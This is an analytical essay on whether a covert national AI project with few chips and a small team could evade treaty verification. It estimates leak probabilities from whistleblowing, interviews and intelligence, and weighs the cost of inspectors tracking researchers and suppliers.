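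AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reports that many members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains. One of the main unknowns is how much a shortage of chips slows research. The group's best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

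If the same ratio held for another factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be

6 × 6 = 36 times slower,

with an interval of about 12 to 64. Something that took four months with all the chips would take 12 years with one per cent of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario but isn't one of its listed authors, gives a similar figure of more than a decade. It puts the hidden share of chips at 1.5 per cent, which is close to the top of the interval, so the typical case in the group's own estimate should be slower still.

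A project that lasts a decade also has a longer human trail than one that lasts a year, because people who leave still know what they saw. If N people work on it at any time and a fraction r of them leave and are replaced each year, the number who have ever known after t years is

N × (1 + r × t).

If a programme employs 550 people and replaces 10 per cent of them each year, 605 people will have worked on it after one year and 1,100 after ten. The turnover figure is illustrative. DeepSeek lost a quarter of one group of senior researchers in little over a year, but a secret project might lose far fewer. Even so, replacing people who retire or fall ill would add to the total over ten years.

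Chip smuggling gives some idea of how visible suppliers can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000, or 45 per cent of the median.

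That is a lot of evidence, given that the people involved in the trade had strong reasons to keep quiet. Yet more than half of the chips in the median estimate left no such evidence, and those were enough for well over 100 clusters the size of V3's. Smuggled chips also pass through foreign companies, often within reach of American investigators, while chips that a government diverts at home may not. A middleman who admits to smuggling servers may not know what the buyer did with them.

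### Is AI shrinking the team?

AI development could require fewer people as AI systems take over some of the work, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Scher notes that humans remain important in AI research for now, but he thinks AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. That would reduce the number of model builders, though people may still have to lead the organisation, build and maintain its data centres, and oversee the AI systems.

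Automation will probably help teams most when they are trying to match an existing model, because much of that work is engineering and they can check their progress against published scores. Teams trying to go beyond the frontier rely more on human judgement about which ideas to pursue.

If AI systems did a quarter of a team's work, the team couldn't simply shrink by a quarter, because someone would have to supervise them. Suppose that supervision took a fifth of the human time that the work used to take. A team of 150 could then become a team of

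150 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 120.

The saving would be smaller if people had to redo much of the work, and larger if the AI systems did a larger share. A secret project would also need its own copy of a capable model and chips to run it, which would leave fewer chips for experiments.

The loss of model builders matters more to a verifier than the drop in the total suggests. If AI halved the model and data staff of a project to match a year-old model, the high estimate would fall from about 550 people to 450, but the 100 missing people would include many of those who understood the project best. With full automation, as many as 350 people might still know that something odd was happening, but perhaps only a few dozen of them would know what the project was.

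AI systems that do AI research would also be harder to find than human researchers. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. He adds that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people. The possible measures he lists include preventing the development and spread of models capable of AI research.

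*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI systems working as engineers could also be witnesses. Governments could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they notice. A violator might remove this training or never add it, but that would require people who knew why they were doing it.

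## Could interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence still expose a team this small?

They could, but inspectors couldn't count on it. If each of 30 people had a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that nobody talked that year would be about three in four. A government could also pick people who are much less likely to talk, and nobody has good data on how low that chance can go. These methods are more likely to work on people around the team, such as suppliers and accountants, if inspectors can reach them.

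### How the three checks work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three checks that rely on people. Employees can report violations through a whistleblower programme, and they may reveal one by accident in an interview. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the suspected country's help, for example by recruiting informants or intercepting messages.

All three checks rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. A whistleblower programme needs only one person to come forward, and each extra team member is another person who might. Interviewers look for contradictions, and the number of pairs of stories that have to match grows much faster than the team, from 435 pairs among 30 people to 11,175 among 150. A larger team also gives an intelligence agency more potential informants. The paper acknowledges that a violator could weaken these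 checks by limiting the secret to a small group of people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance.

Ordinary tools for secure communication don't protect whistleblowers whose employer films them or has tampered with their computers. The paper therefore proposes that employees regularly visit a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. All visits would last equally long, so that a long one wouldn't identify a whistleblower. Employees could also check their employer's declarations there.

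Some companies that supply AI developers have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors could interview only the most relevant ones. The inspected state might leave some of these people out or send impostors. Inspectors could look for missing people by checking publications, and could test whether interviewees know what their jobs require. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

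In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that such programmes would work when a state's security is at stake. The state could keep witnesses away from inspectors, employ only loyal people, or threaten potential whistleblowers' families. Even an honest state would have trouble clearing itself, because it can document what a known team does but can't easily show that no other team exists. For the rest of their analysis, Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblowing helps in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects.

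States may also refuse interviews that could expose unrelated secrets. One theoretical solution is to have each interviewee give a single yes-or-no response and tell the inspectors only the combined result. This would protect both the state and the whistleblower, but inspectors would learn only that something was wrong, not where to look.

### How likely is a leak?

Suppose each of n people has the same chance p of disclosing a project in a given year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance of at least one disclosure is then

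1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to groups of 30, 150 and 356 people. Thirty is the low estimate of how many people must know a hidden project's purpose, 150 is the number of researchers and engineers on DeepSeek-V3, and 356 is the number of authors on seven DeepSeek papers. The first two leak rates are assumptions. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) provides the others, which are its highest and lowest estimates from three exposed scandals.

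| Chance that one person talks in a year | 30 people | 150 people | 356 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (assumed) | 26 per cent | 78 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent (assumed) | 3 per cent | 14 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 0.0245 per cent (Grimes, highest) | 0.7 per cent | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 0.0004 per cent (Grimes, lowest) | 0.01 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 0.15 per cent |

The leak rate matters more here than team size. A team of 30 at the 1 per cent rate is three times as likely to leak as a group of 356 at Grimes's highest rate. At his lowest rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with at most a 5 per cent chance of exposure. That is more than twice the high estimate of the number of people involved in a hidden project to match a year-old model.

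### Where the leak rates come from

Grimes wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He looked at three real cases: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that.

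| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004 per cent |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004 per cent |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245 per cent |

The figure of 30,000 counts the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, so that his rates would be too low rather than too high. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, its rate would be 0.04 per cent, a hundred times higher. Counting only the FBI's 28 hair analysts, who were at the centre of that scandal, would raise the scandal's rate to 0.44 per cent.

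But the sample contains only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate could also be much lower. Grimes accepts that this may bias his estimates. He thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset the bias, but there is no way to check. Hagen also finds the three cases too few and too different to support a general rate. The Tuskegee doctors, for example, had published their results in medical journals.

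Readers also pointed out a mathematical error (PLOS ONE, *Reader Comments*, 2016), which Grimes corrected within weeks (*Correction*, 2016). The error affected only groups whose size changes over time, so it doesn't change the rates above.

The most useful criticism for inspectors, which Hagen discusses, is the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, which gave them a chance to find out. They were colleagues who noticed that something was wrong, and a small, isolated team has few such colleagues.

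At least two of the whistleblowers had complained internally first. Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors at the FBI several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997, and Peter Buxtun went to the press about Tuskegee after his managers did not take his concerns seriously. If either man had met regularly with an outside inspector, the public might have learned of that scandal years earlier.

Exposure can also come too late. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies only need to stay secret until they achieve their aim. DeepSeek-V3's final run took about eight weeks, so a hidden project of that size might be finished within a year or two. A leak after that could still lead to sanctions, but the government would already have the model.

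### Why people's decisions are not independent

The simple formula and Grimes's model, which he restates in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, both treat disclosures as independent events. But the same officials would choose all the members of a secret team, and the members would face the same threats. If the vetting works for one member, it has probably worked for most.

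When loyalty varies between whole teams, a large team helps inspectors less than the formula suggests. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the government has assembled a completely loyal team, and a 50 per cent chance that each member has a 2 per cent chance of talking in a year. The average leak rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that someone in a team of 150 talks falls from 78 per cent to 48 per cent, and adding staff cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

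People also react to the same events and to one another. A purge or a change of government could lead several members to talk in the same month after years of silence. The rest may stay quiet if the first whistleblower goes to prison, but if that person escapes safely, others may come forward, and their accounts will make the first account more believable.

### Can inspectors make people more likely to talk?

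*Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members risk little and gain a lot by exposing it. A treaty could change both the risks and the rewards. Anonymous visits would lower the risk, and Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary in a neutral country for whistleblowers and their families. Including families matters because a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

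The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information brings in, and paid them about $600 million in 2023. A secret government project might never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. To discourage false accusations, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when inspectors can confirm a report independently.

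On the simple formula, a 90 per cent chance of hearing from at least one member within a year requires a leak rate of 1.5 per cent for a team of 150 and 7.4 per cent for a team of 30. In the smaller team, about one member in 14 would have to be willing to talk each year, which is a lot to expect of people a government chose for their loyalty.

Regular interviews could also expose a team whose members never decide to talk, because one of them may make a mistake. If each interview had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a contradiction, 20 interviews would have a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and well-rehearsed interviewees might contradict themselves much less often. The inspectors would also have to interview the right people.

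A disclosure doesn't prove a violation. Hagen points to people who claimed some part in President Kennedy's assassination without settling the matter. After an ambiguous tip, inspectors could ask the government for an explanation and then investigate particular sites or employees more closely. Intelligence agencies may have good evidence that they can't reveal without exposing their sources, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

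### How many researchers could inspectors track?

Under Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, interviews and monitoring would cover people who used to do research that the treaty bans or who now work in neighbouring fields. Inspectors could also station auditors in high-risk organisations. The table roughly estimates the workload for pools of three sizes.

| People tracked | Inspectors needed for interviews and routine checks | Job changes to check each year | Staff needed to watch everyone around the clock |
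|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

The calculation assumes that each person takes up five of an inspector's 220 working days a year, that one person in five changes jobs each year, and that keeping two watchers on duty at all times takes ten staff. The assumed turnover is plausible, given how many senior researchers have left DeepSeek.

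Interviewing 5,000 people a year is therefore quite practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a few hundred inspectors. A coalition of large countries could afford to interview even 50,000, though investigators would then have 10,000 job changes to look into, nearly all of them innocent. Constant physical surveillance would be impractical for more than a small number of suspects.

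The bigger difficulty is knowing whom to list. As DeepSeek showed, a list of leading laboratories' staff can miss almost an entire team. Expanding it from 5,000 names to 50,000 would help only if the new names included the right trading-firm engineers and recent graduates.

In their Oxford-led report, Harack and colleagues call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible". They argue that accounting for everyone who could know a fact is extremely difficult, while accounting for all advanced AI chips is comparatively easy. But the draft treaty doesn't require complete coverage of people, and it also controls chips. Scher is also one of the report's many authors, who don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

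Some specialists are few enough to track. If a treaty relied on security features in AI chips, a government trying to defeat them would probably need experts in hardware security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites one academic's estimate that the United States had only 100 to 200 researchers in this field, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that were very good at finding weaknesses. Another academic put the number in Europe at 200 or more. These guesses leave out East Asia, but inspectors could plausibly give most of the leading experts a chance to report being approached.

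Governments could also give researchers a reason to stay in touch. The notes to the draft treaty mention the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. With similar grants, inspectors would know where many specialists were without having to follow them.

Tracking would seriously intrude on the lives of thousands of people under no suspicion. Harack and colleagues note that some controls on staff would require extreme limits on personal liberty, which liberal countries would find hard to accept. They also consider having AI systems monitor key employees continuously, but warn that such a system would be a very attractive target for spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Whistleblower programmes are much less intrusive because employees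 choose whether to say anything.

### Do the checks still work against a lean team?

There is strong reason to doubt that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence would expose a team this small when a government already owns the chips. At Grimes's highest leak rate, a team the size of DeepSeek-V3's would have a 96 per cent chance of getting through a year without a disclosure. A smaller team would have an even higher chance.

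The case that a team this small could still be exposed depends mainly on people outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suppliers, construction workers, and finance, procurement and legal staff as possible witnesses to an undeclared cluster. The earlier high estimate for a project to match a year-old model was 549 people, about 200 of whom would have to know its purpose.

Suppose each of those 200 has a 0.1 per cent chance of talking in a year, and each of the other 349 has a 0.02 per cent chance, because they don't realise that anything is wrong. The chance of at least one disclosure is then 24 per cent, not much higher than the 18 per cent from the 200 alone. If inspectors show the 349 what their employers have declared, and each person's chance of reporting something rises to 0.5 per cent, the total becomes 86 per cent. With the low estimate of 73 people, 30 of whom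 know the purpose, the same change raises the total from 4 per cent to 22 per cent.

These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on giving partial witnesses something to check. Inspectors also need to be able to meet those witnesses. A chip supplier or power company has many customers and may operate in a country that wants the treaty to work, so its staff should be fairly easy to reach, unlike the guards and technicians at a secret military site. A government that already has the chips, the building and the electricity can ensure that most witnesses are hard to reach, but a private company or a government that still has to buy its hardware cannot.

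Inspectors with limited resources would therefore probably learn more from 500 interviews at chip suppliers, power companies and construction firms than from adding 500 researchers to a list of 5,000.
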